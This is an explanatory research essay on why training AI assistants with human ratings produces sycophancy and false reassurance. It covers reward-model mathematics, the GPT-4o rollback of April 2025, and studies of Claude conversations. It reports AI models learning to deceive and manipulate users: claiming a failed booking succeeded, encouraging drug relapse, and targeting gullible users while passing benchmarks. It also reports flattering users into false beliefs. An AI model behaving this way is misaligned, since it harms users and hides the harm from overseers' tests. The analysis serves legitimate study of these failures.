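The warmer models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models', and 8.6 points higher on medical questions. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. When users added a false belief to the question, the gap was 11 points.

Further training can damage a model in unexpected ways, so something other than warmth might have caused this. To check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same replies rewritten in a cold style. These models did about as well as the original models or better. Most of the warm models also kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they hadn't simply become less capable. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, had a similar but smaller and less consistent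 effect.

Tone may not have been the only cause of the models' lower reliability. In the 2025 preprint of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the instructions for rewriting replies asked for "sincere reassurance and encouragement" as well as caring language, so the models may have learned to reassure people as well as to sound friendly.

Some experiments combine reassurance with agreement. Naveed and Fain told their most flattering assistant to make the user feel confident and never to contradict her. These instructions conflict when an owner writes that she is finished, because reassuring her means contradicting her. By contrast, the three assistants in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* had identical instructions on tone, so people more likely preferred the sycophantic one because it affirmed their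 views than because of its tone.

Most of the mistakes in the warmth experiment weren't comforting, either. In one example, a user who has been feeling down says she thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees, though the idea of a flat Earth comforts nobody. The experiment shows that training for warmth makes models less accurate and more inclined to agree, especially with sad people. A warm assistant might therefore reassure a frightened shop owner, or it might agree with her that her situation is hopeless.

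### Whether a broad definition is enough

One could argue that all this is sycophancy in a broad sense, and that researchers already use the term that way. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) gives this some support. It reviews 70 papers and sorts the behaviours that researchers have called sycophantic. One category covers answers that put emotional comfort first through warmth, reassurance or withheld criticism, but only 5 of the papers dealt with it, compared with 44 on giving way to a user's factual or logical errors.

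They also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74. Subtler behaviours aimed at the user as a person, including putting comfort first, averaged only 0.14. Most of these were mild, such as mirroring the user's style or keeping a generally positive tone. The survey didn't include a false forecast of recovery, so the low average doesn't show that the experts would excuse one.

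"Sycophancy" is a broad term, which becomes a problem only when people treat it as a single quantity. Ye and colleagues note that Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, a benchmark of whether models give way when a user disputes a fact, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. They also describe *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), which found that agreement and praise are separable inside a model, so researchers can increase or decrease one without changing the other. When a user is afraid, reassuring them means disagreeing with their fear. A developer who has only one sycophancy score could therefore improve it and still make false reassurance worse.

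### Beliefs that nobody would want

Assistants also validate unpleasant beliefs, such as a user's belief that people are persecuting her, which is not what we would expect if assistants learn to supply comfort. Anderson and colleagues discuss reports of conversations in which users expressed fear or uncertainty about what was happening to them, and the assistant kept affirming the frightening interpretation instead of suggesting a mundane one.

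Perhaps the comfort comes from being vindicated. A frightened person will prefer an answer that confirms her fear whenever the pleasure of hearing that she was right exceeds the relief of hearing that the fear is mistaken. That relief is probably large for the worried owner of a financially sound shop. For someone who believes that a rival is sabotaging her business, it may be small, or the news may even be unwelcome, because if there is no sabotage she may have to accept that she ran the business badly.

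There is some evidence that $v$ is real. In another experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. They rated the sycophantic one higher for understanding and care, and higher still for validation and recognition of their strengths, but no better for practical advice. But the experiment didn't separate people's hopes from their fears, so it can't show whether the pleasure of being right outweighs the pain of bad news.

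If being agreed with always counts as comfort, then every answer that agrees with the user is reassuring by definition, and reassurance no longer differs from agreement. It is clearer to use "hoped-for answer" only for what the user wants to be true, and to treat the pleasure of being right as a separate reason for liking an answer.

A simpler explanation is that the assistant learned to agree from people with pleasant beliefs and now agrees with everyone else too, including people who get nothing from it. Ratings could help decide between the two explanations. If frightened people rate an answer that confirms their fear above a kind and accurate denial, vindication is a good explanation. If they rate the denial higher and assistants confirm the fear anyway, the habit probably came from elsewhere in the training data.

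## How comparison data teach a reward model to favour comfort

Raters who compare two answers to the shop owner's question may only slightly prefer the reassuring one, but training can turn that preference into a large change in what the assistant writes. Shapira and colleagues worked out when this happens by analysing how raters' choices shape rewards and how rewards shape the assistant's answers.

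They model agreement with a false stance that the user has stated or implied, rather than comfort. However, their results about the trained assistant hold for any measurable feature of an answer, and their results about rewards require only that answers fall into two groups, so the same mathematics covers answers that falsely reassure. Applying it to comfort is still an inference, because it assumes that raters favour reassuring answers, and only data can show whether they do.

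### From raters' choices to rewards

The shop is failing, so answers that forecast recovery are reassuring but false, and answers that forecast failure are accurate. The reward gap for this prompt is the average reward of the reassuring answers minus that of the accurate ones, with both averages giving more weight to answers the starting model writes more often.

Only comparisons between a reassuring answer and an accurate one can create a gap. A rater who compares two reassuring answers shows which style of reassurance she prefers, but not whether she would have preferred the truth. Shapira and colleagues therefore look only at mixed pairs. For each pair they take the probability $P$ that a rater picks the reassuring answer (in their own case, the agreeing one) and convert it to log-odds. The average over all mixed pairs is their mixed-pair bias statistic,

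$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P}{1-P}\right].$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that one answer beats another equal the difference between their rewards. So if raters' choices fit that model, the reward gap equals $B$. If 60% of raters choose the reassuring answer in every mixed pair, the gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.405. The gap is zero if raters split evenly and about −0.405 if 60% prefer the accurate answer.

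$B$ can be positive even if raters don't think failing shops generally recover. Shapira and colleagues point out that raters can favour whatever the user believes, and so reward opposite claims in answers to different users. Raters might favour comforting answers in the same way, preferring a forecast of recovery for an owner who wants to keep her shop and a forecast of failure for one who hopes for a reason to close. A reward model trained on their choices could then learn to favour the answer the user hopes for, even if the data contained as many forecasts of failure as of recovery.

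### From rewards to the assistant's answers

Developers train the policy to earn high rewards without moving too far from the starting model. If training finds the best possible trade-off, the probability of answer $y$ becomes

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one, and $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure. A higher $\beta$ means a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model. (Many papers use $\beta$ for the penalty itself, so there a higher $\beta$ means less pressure.)

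Suppose the starting model writes a reassuring answer 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4, and every reassuring answer has a reward 0.405 higher than every accurate one. Each unit of $\beta$ multiplies the odds by $e^{0.405}$, or about 1.5. At $\beta = 1$ the odds are 1.5 to 4, so about 27% of answers are reassuring. The table gives the share of reassuring answers for this starting model and for two others that reassure less often.

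| Share before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 27.3% | 65.5% | 93.5% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7.1% | 36.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.75% | 5.5% |

An assistant that answered in proportion to its raters' preferences would reassure the owner 60% of the time. In the first row, the trained assistant reassures her more often than that by $\beta = 5$, and at $\beta = 10$ it almost never gives her the accurate forecast, which 40% of raters preferred.

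The general result behind this calculation is a covariance theorem. Let $g$ measure any behaviour in an answer, such as whether it falsely reassures. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\; e^{\beta r}\big).$$

The left side is how much more common the behaviour becomes. The covariance on the right is positive if the starting model's answers that show the behaviour tend to have a higher $e^{\beta r}$ than those that don't. The theorem does not require $g$ to be agreement, so it also applies to false reassurance. Training makes false reassurance more common exactly when it is overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward answers.

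For a behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, the change is

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z},$$

where $p$ is the behaviour's starting share, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among answers that show it, and $m_0$ is the average among answers that don't. For the shop at $\beta = 1$, this is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times (1.5 - 1)/1.1$, or about 7 percentage points, which takes the share from 20% to 27%.

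The factor $p(1-p)$ explains why a confident starting model is less affected. If the model almost never endorses the false answer, $p$ is close to zero and so is the change. Most models are certain of the capital of France whatever the user suggests, but they have good reason to be uncertain about a shop's prospects after seeing a page of figures. Questions about people's hopes are therefore more exposed than questions of fact. This also fits the finding in *Machine Bullshit* that deceptive claims grew most when the model had no information about the truth.

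Confidence slows the process but doesn't stop it. In the table's second row, a model that starts out reassuring in one of every hundred answers ends up doing so more than a third of the time at $\beta = 10$. The product $p(1-p)$ is also small when $p$ is close to one, but such a model already reassures nearly everyone before training begins.

Developers can also leave the policy as it is and use the reward model to choose between drafts. In best-of-$N$ selection, the model writes $N$ answers and the user sees the one with the highest reward. If every reassuring answer outscores every accurate one, the owner gets an accurate forecast only when all $N$ drafts are accurate. With a starting share of 20%, the chance that she gets reassurance instead is

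$$1 - 0.8^N,$$

which is about 59% for four drafts and 97% for sixteen. The size of the gap makes no difference here. Selection uses only the ranking, so a 51% preference among raters would have the same effect as a 99% preference.

These selection figures depend heavily on the assumption that every answer in a group gets the same reward. Suppose instead that rewards within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the two averages still differ by 0.405. Many accurate answers then outscore many reassuring ones, and selection raises the share of reassuring answers only to about 27% with four drafts and 33% with sixteen. The training figures stay the same, because the extra spread raises the average of $e^{\beta r}$ by the same factor in both groups. Shapira and colleagues prove a covariance result for best-of-$N$ as well, with an answer's rank among the starting model's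 answers in place of $e^{\beta r}$.

### When a majority of raters is not enough

Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap need not be positive when most raters prefer the reassuring answer, however large the majority. The gap is an average of log-odds, so a few comparisons that the reassuring answer loses by a wide margin can outweigh many that it wins narrowly.

Suppose nine in ten reassuring answers sound sensible, and each beats an accurate answer 60% of the time. The tenth promises the owner that she will be rich by spring, and beats an accurate answer only 1% of the time. Raters still choose the reassuring answer in 54% of mixed pairs. But the log-odds are about 0.405 for a 60% chance and −4.6 for a 1% chance, so the average log-odds are $0.9 \times 0.405 - 0.1 \times 4.6$, or about −0.09. The reward model now scores reassuring answers slightly lower, on average, than accurate ones.

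This protects the owner less than it seems to. The sign of the average gap determines whether reassurance becomes more or less common only when optimisation pressure is weak. In this example, reassurance becomes rarer only if $\beta$ is below about 0.1. Above that, training mostly stops the assistant from making absurd promises, and it makes plausible ones more often. At $\beta = 1$, the share of reassuring answers rises from 20% to 25%.

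Strong optimisation pressure can also reduce reassurance. Suppose ordinary accurate answers receive a reward of 0 and reassuring answers 0.405, but one accurate answer in a hundred is outstanding and receives 3, perhaps because it gives both the bleak forecast and a workable plan for getting out of the lease. At $\beta = 1$ the share of reassurance still rises, from 20% to 24%. At $\beta = 2$ it falls to 10%, because the assistant writes the outstanding answer much more often. Shapira and colleagues give an abstract example of the same reversal. The reversal requires the starting model to write such an answer at least occasionally, and raters to recognise how good it is.

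### What the calculation assumes

The 94% in the table depends on illustrative values of $\beta$ and assumes that the learned reward is the only one in use, so it isn't a forecast for any real assistant. Real developers also reward correctness and other qualities, and Shapira and colleagues derive a corrected reward that would stop training from making agreement more common. In the shop example, an extra reward of 0.5 for accurate answers would reverse the direction of change, if the developer could tell which answers were accurate.

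The theory also assumes perfect training, in which the reward model learns from unlimited comparisons and can represent any pattern of rewards, and the policy reaches the best possible trade-off. Real reward models learn from limited comparisons and make mistakes. A policy may learn to exploit those mistakes, which could make reassurance more or less common than the theory predicts.

Raters' choices may not fit the Bradley–Terry model either, since it requires all the answers to a prompt to lie on a single scale of quality. For this case Shapira and colleagues prove a weaker result,

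$$\text{reward gap} \;\geq\; B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error in predicting mixed comparisons, and all the probabilities involved lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. If those probabilities lie between 20% and 80% and the average error is 5 percentage points, a $B$ of 0.405 still guarantees a gap of at least 0.09. With an average error of 7 points it guarantees nothing. They also construct a case with four possible answers in which $B$ is about 0.32 and the gap is nevertheless slightly negative, so the condition does matter.

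### Why the same choices can have different causes

Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose the reassuring answer. Very different groups of raters could produce that result.

| What the 60 have in common | What might change their choice |
| --- | --- |
| They misread the accounts and believe the shop will recover | Learning what happened to the shop |
| They suspect it will fail but want the recovery to be true | A strong reason to put accuracy first |
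| They ignore the forecast and like the kinder wording | An equally kind answer with a bleak forecast |

The record and the gap of 0.405 are the same in every case. A developer who only wanted to predict how raters would choose between these two answers would need no more information.

The cause matters once the policy starts writing answers that nobody has compared. A bleak forecast in very kind words, for example, would please raters who like kindness but not raters who want good news. If every kind answer in the comparison data was also hopeful, the data can't separate the two features, and the reward model may reward both. The remedy also depends on the cause. Better guidelines and fact-checking would help raters who misread accounts but would do little for raters who never considered the forecast.

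*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives the same account of how training amplifies a bias among raters, but proposes that the rater's state at the time of rating may also cause the bias. It includes a proposed audit to detect this.

Experiments can separate some of these causes. A developer could have every forecast written in both a warm and a cold style, or tell half the raters how the shop fared. Data that include owners who fear their shops will fail can also separate agreement from comfort. Suppose that agreeing with the owner adds $a$ to an answer's reward and giving her the answer she hopes for adds $c$. When she expects recovery, the reassuring answer does both, so its reward exceeds the discouraging answer's by $c + a$. When she expects failure, the reassuring answer earns $c$ and the discouraging one earns $a$, so the difference is $c - a$.

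Suppose raters choose reassurance 60% of the time for hopeful owners and 45% of the time for fearful ones. The two gaps are then 0.405 and −0.201, so $c$, the preference for comfort, is about 0.10 and $a$, the preference for agreement, is about 0.30. Agreement therefore accounts for most of the apparent preference for comfort among hopeful owners. Data from hopeful owners alone would give only the sum $c + a$.

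Even after such experiments, a harder problem remains. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann treat behaviour as the result of both what a person wants and how she chooses. They prove that almost any set of wants is compatible with the observed behaviour, given a suitable account of how the person chooses. A rater who picks the reassuring answer may want comfort and be choosing well, or she may want the truth and be choosing badly because the answer comforts her.

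Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation of a rater's choices isn't enough to work out what she wants, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any sensible one. One is that she is perfectly rational and wants only to make exactly the choices she makes. Another is that she wants the opposite and gets everything wrong. To rule these out, an observer has to assume something about how people make mistakes, an assumption that can't be derived from behaviour alone.

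Developers who fit a Bradley–Terry model assume, usually without saying so, that the rater pursues what she wants with some random error. They therefore count any consistent pattern in her choices as something she wants, including a bias toward good news.

The theorem concerns what can be inferred from behaviour without other assumptions, but people usually make many assumptions when they interpret behaviour. If someone trips on the stairs, nobody concludes that they wanted to fall. Since people usually say they want truth from AI, a developer could reasonably treat their choices of comforting falsehoods as mistakes. But she would be deciding that what people say they want counts for more than what they pick, which she couldn't learn from comparisons alone, however many she collected.

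### What the preference data show

*Towards understanding sycophancy in language models*, by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, found that raters preferred agreeable answers. As Shapira and colleagues describe the result, this preference remained after the analysis controlled for truthfulness and other qualities, so it is less likely that raters preferred agreeable answers simply because they were more often right. The result doesn't show why raters liked these answers, and it concerns agreement with people's beliefs rather than their hopes. Sharma and colleagues also tested Anthropic's own preference model, but their evidence comes from data and assistants that are now several years old.

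Shapira and colleagues found that agreement outscored correction on roughly 30–40% of prompts by measuring reward gaps directly. They started from trivia questions, questions about common misconceptions and some mathematics problems, and had the user get something wrong. In some prompts, the user tentatively suggested an incorrect answer. In others, the user objected to the assistant's first answer and asked whether it was certain. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first. Public reward models then scored all 128.

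In one example, a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and guesses that it does. The agreeing answer says this is basically right, while the correcting answer explains that it can't happen. Agreeing answers scored higher on slightly more prompts when the user challenged an earlier answer. The share was similar for three reward models of very different sizes. Even the largest, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), was small by current standards. Companies' own reward models may behave differently.

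The instructions may also have changed the style of the answers as well as the level of agreement. A model told to support the user and never acknowledge that she could be wrong will probably sound more encouraging and more certain. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have been responding partly to this style, and they didn't control for the answers' length or sentiment. So it's still unclear whether a preference for encouragement would extend to encouraging falsehoods or be satisfied by a kind tone.

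Few of these prompts involved a comforting belief. One involved the claim that muscle turns into fat, which hardly anyone hopes is true. In another, the user asks the assistant for its favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is no false belief to correct. The 30–40% is therefore an estimate of how often reward models favour agreement about facts, and the figure for false reassurance could be higher or lower.

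They also tested whether the gap predicts what optimisation does. They separated the prompts with a positive gap from those with a negative one and applied best-of-$N$ selection to answers from a different model. As $N$ increased, the selected answers agreed with the user's mistake more often on the positive prompts and less often on the negative ones. This supports the theory, but the test isn't very demanding, because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and selected the answers.

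More surprisingly, a public model was more sycophantic across all the prompts after reinforcement learning than before it, although the gap was negative on most of them. One possible reason is that counting prompts ignores the size of each gap and how often the starting model already agreed. Another is that the model's developers may have used a different reward model from those in the study.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) examines what raters reward in three public datasets. MultiPref contains about 10,000 comparisons judged by both experts and non-experts. The researchers also used 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes between two assistants, and about 8,000 from PRISM, which concentrates on controversial and value-laden topics. For each pair of answers, an AI model marked which one showed more of a given trait, such as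 friendliness, or that the trait didn't apply. The researchers then compared these marks with the raters' choices.

They report agreement beyond chance, which converts directly into how often raters chose the answer with more of the trait. The figures in brackets show the share of pairs in which the two answers differed on the trait.

| Trait | MultiPref | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
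| Friendlier tone | 71% (30%) | 53% (36%) | 62% (41%) |
| More optimistic | 70% (13%) | 58% (12%) | 64% (22%) |
| More factually correct | 76% (14%) | 68% (30%) | 76% (26%) |
| Reinforces the user's beliefs more | 50% (2%) | 68% (5%) | 57% (8%) |
| Agrees with the user even if wrong | 32% (2%) | 65% (5%) | 46% (5%) |

MultiPref's raters clearly favoured warmth but were indifferent to whether an answer reinforced the user's beliefs. When one answer went along with a factual mistake more than the other, they usually rejected it. If these raters were typical, a reward model trained on their choices would favour friendly answers that correct the user's mistakes.

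Chatbot Arena's voters had almost the opposite tastes. They cared little about friendliness, but they chose the answer that agreed with a mistaken user about 65% of the time. PRISM's raters fell in between, mildly preferring the answer that didn't agree. People in both Chatbot Arena and PRISM judge answers to their own messages, so having a stake in the conversation can't by itself explain the difference. The topics and the assistants that wrote the answers also differ.

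The figures for agreement with a mistaken user come from only 2–5% of the pairs, a few hundred at most in each dataset. A preference that applies so rarely has little effect on the average conversation, and Findeis and colleagues rank traits by a measure that accounts for how often each one applies. By that measure, agreeing with a mistaken user scores between −0.01 and 0.02 in all three datasets, compared with 0.12 for friendliness in MultiPref. But the covariance theorem applies to each prompt separately. If a reward model learns to favour agreement on the few prompts where users are wrong, training can make agreement much more common there, even though those prompts contribute almost nothing to the overall score.

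Optimism is the trait closest to comfort, and raters favoured it in all three datasets. Most of that optimism may have been justified, and optimistic answers may also have been friendlier or more complete. Findeis and colleagues warn that a correlation doesn't show why raters preferred an answer. Raters favoured factual correctness even more than optimism, which suggests that accuracy can compete with optimism when raters can recognise it.

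The AI model's marks are another reason for caution about these results. Two of the researchers labelled about a hundred pairs by hand for ten of the traits. The AI model picked the same answer as they did 95% of the time for length, but only 64% of the time for factual correctness. The ten traits didn't include friendliness, optimism or those about the user's beliefs. The datasets also don't mark which optimistic answers turned out to be false, and the shop owner's case depends on those answers.

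## Training on users' own ratings

When the owner of the failing shop rates an answer about her own prospects, her rating reflects both what she believes and what she hopes is true. A paid rater might share her belief but not her hope. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a chat app come from people in the owner's position, so an assistant trained on those ratings may learn to favour comfort more strongly than one trained on paid raters' choices.

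### Whether askers rate differently from strangers

Raters tend to favour answers that match what they already think, which Shapira and colleagues call self-agreement. When a question contains a misconception, the person who asked it always shares that misconception, but an independent rater shares it only some of the time. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on people's ratings of answers to their own questions produces more sycophantic reward models and assistants than training on ratings from independent people.

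The effect could be large. Suppose the owner wrongly expects a recovery, raters who share her belief choose the reassuring answer 80% of the time, and other raters choose it 45% of the time. If strangers do the rating and one in five shares her mistake, the reassuring answer wins 52% of comparisons and the reward gap is 0.08. If owners like her rate the answers they receive, it wins 80% and the gap is 1.39. At $\beta = 1$, an assistant that gave the reassuring answer 20% of the time before training would give it 21% of the time after training on strangers' ratings and 50% after training on owners' ratings.

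The conjecture is that raters favour answers that match what they believe, which may differ from what they want to be true. If the shop owner is hopeful, wanting the shop to survive should make her rate reassurance even higher. If she is afraid, she has a reason to favour the bleak forecast, because she believes it, and a reason to favour the hopeful one, because she wants it to be true. Training on owners' ratings could therefore make an assistant much more sycophantic without making it any more likely to give frightened people false reassurance.

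The owner also has some advantages as a rater. She knows her customers and her lease, so she can catch mistakes about them. She also loses money if she acts on a bad forecast, and in Brunnermeier and Parker's model, beliefs become more accurate as the stakes rise. But her losses depend on what she does with the forecast, not on how she rates it. She can enjoy a hopeful forecast, give it a thumbs-up and still pay an accountant to check it before she borrows against her house.

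Shapira and colleagues don't test the conjecture, and the datasets that Findeis and colleagues examined give mixed evidence. In Chatbot Arena, people who rated their own conversations favoured answers that agreed with mistakes, but in PRISM they didn't. A cleaner test would have different kinds of rater judge the same answers to the same questions.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that in some of Anthropic's early data collection, the paid raters talked to the model themselves. This suggests an experiment comparing paid raters who didn't write the question, paid raters who did, and users with a real problem. The difference between the first two groups would show the effect of having written the question, and the difference between the last two would show the effect of having something at stake.

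Williams and colleagues also identify a weakness of users' ratings that doesn't depend on how much anyone wants comfort. The user who judges the reply also wrote the message, which often shows her mood and hopes, so training can teach the assistant to fit its answer to them. An assistant normally has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so training on paid raters' judgments can only find answers that please raters on average.

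### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, following several earlier ones. Its engineers tested many small changes separately and then combined them. According to OpenAI, the changes included better use of user feedback, improved memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

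In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed what happened next for The New York Times, using interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI narrowed many candidate versions to the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. It then ran A/B tests, in which different users receive different versions and the company compares the results. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

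OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to each new model before release, in what it informally called vibe checks. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the Times that HH had felt off to them. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

The accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, that some testers worried more about tone and style, and that some said the model felt slightly off. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

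OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Its other evaluations looked good, and its A/B tests measured whether people liked and used the model, so flattery that people enjoyed could only improve the results. OpenAI launched the model because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

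There are two possible explanations for why users liked HH in tests but complained about it so soon afterwards. People who complain in public aren't a random sample, and some may have been especially alert to flattery. Praise also feels different when people can see what others were told. Someone who hears that her idea is brilliant may enjoy it until she sees that ChatGPT has told other people the same thing. Neither explanation has direct evidence, but both are consistent with the A/B tests having accurately measured what people liked in private.

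OpenAI gave two public explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the second, published on 2 May, it said in more detail that the thumbs reward and other changes had weakened the main reward signal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis, that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. In the May explanation, OpenAI described its account as an early assessment and didn't include an experiment that removed only the thumbs reward. The episode is therefore good evidence that changing the mixture of rewards made the model more sycophantic, but weaker evidence about how much the thumbs reward contributed.

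The model was apparently sycophantic before the April changes, which is another reason not to blame that reward for everything. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG, that didn't include those changes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too, and that OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the model sycophantic and annoying.

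The April model did more than comfort users. OpenAI said it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. If users' ratings caused this behaviour, they rewarded validation at least as much as good news.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase and said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company wrote that it cared more about whether people had done what they came to do than about time spent or clicks. It still tracked whether they returned, as a sign that the product was useful.

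That month it also released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Outside researchers found it safer in conversations about mental health, but some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in October the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. OpenAI now let customers choose from several personalities, including a friendly one.

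Some people remained attached to GPT-4o. Fortune (2026) reported that about 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026. That could be around 100,000 people, and some of them protested, partly because they found the newer model's personality cold. Their attachment doesn't prove that they wanted falsehoods, since warmth and familiarity could also explain it.

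### Training on simulated users

Training an assistant to exploit real people as an experiment would be unethical, so Williams and colleagues used simulated users. Language models generated the users' messages and their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training.

The researchers used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each conversation, not a comparison between two answers. In each round, the current assistant talked to simulated users, and the researchers collected the especially positive and especially negative ratings. Training on these made the assistant more likely to produce the kinds of answer that had earned a thumbs-up. The next round used the updated assistant, and the process continued until ratings stopped improving.

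The researchers built four tasks, with ratings designed so that harmful answers could earn approval:

| Task | What the simulated user wanted | What the assistant learned to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy | Support for something harmful, such as returning to drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | A ticket, when the booking tool had failed | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice | Help deciding whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
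| Politics | An answer to a question that revealed a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, even though the original model rarely showed most of them. Williams and colleagues found similar increases with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

The booking task is the clearest case of false reassurance. The assistant tells the user what she hopes to hear, that her booking went through. She hasn't claimed this herself, so the assistant isn't agreeing with a belief she stated. She can't see that the tool failed, and she rates the assistant before she reaches the airport. Telling her about the error tends to earn a thumbs-down, although she would be much better off knowing. The political task instead rewards agreement, and in the therapy task the user states the desire she wants the assistant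 to support, so reassuring her also means agreeing with her.

Most real people who confide in a chatbot presumably don't want it to encourage a drug habit. Williams and colleagues therefore changed the therapy task so that only some users, whom they called gameable, rewarded the assistant for harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded sensible advice. The assistant was given background information suggesting that the gameable users were gullible or overly dependent on it and that the others made their own decisions.

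Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the assistant learned to encourage them to do harmful things while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers saw little sign that the effect would fade with even smaller groups. The assistant didn't need to be told that these users were gullible, because it could also distinguish them by other differences in their background information.

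A small minority of gameable users is enough to teach the assistant harmful behavior because it can treat them differently from everyone else. Suppose harmful encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by 1 and lowers anyone else's by 1. Encouraging everyone would lower the assistant's average rating by 0.96, while encouraging only the 2% who are gameable would raise it by 0.02. The gain is small, but no ratings from the other 98% offset it, because those users never receive the harmful answers. This follows from the covariance theorem, which applies to each prompt separately.

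For the same reason, average scores can easily miss the problem. Williams and colleagues ran public tests for sycophancy and toxic language on their trained assistants and often found little change. When only 2% of users in the therapy task were gameable, the assistant's scores were the same as the original model's. To detect the problem, a developer would have had to test the assistant with messages like those users'. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some tasks, but in others it led the assistant to learn subtler forms of manipulation.

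The researchers also had the trained assistants write out private reasoning before replying. This reasoning nearly always justified the harmful answer as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what she had said. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning), after the human habit that Kunda described. The comparison is loose, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer.

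These experiments show what training does once exploitable ratings exist, but not how common such ratings are. The simulated users rewarded harmful answers because the researchers designed them to. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice task was unrealistic, since users who took up a harmful habit had a good experience and then rated the assistant more highly. They reply that their argument needs only a few real users to give exploitable ratings, and that is hard to deny. However, the therapy result also depends on the model being able to identify those users reliably from the conversation. Real people may give weaker and less consistent clues than simulated users whose background information describes their character.

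### What users rated highly in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. The lead author, Mrinank Sharma, had also led Anthropic's earlier research on what raters prefer. One model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and another rated the rest using written criteria. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale from none to severe. To protect privacy, the researchers read only summaries of groups of similar conversations.

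The researchers looked for conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality, value judgments or actions. Among the severe cases, potential to distort beliefs was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. They calculate that at that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these.

That isn't an estimate of how often people receive false comfort. The severe category covers answers that confirm delusions or supply fabricated information. Telling the shop owner she would recover, despite her accounts, would more likely fall into the moderate category, which includes validating questionable beliefs. The researchers found moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, roughly 5% on health, and less than 1% on software development.

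The assistant most often validated something the user already thought, and rarely invented a false belief from nothing. The next most common problem was false precision about things nobody could know. The most common subject of these beliefs was what other people were thinking or feeling, but future outcomes, such as a business's prospects, were also common.

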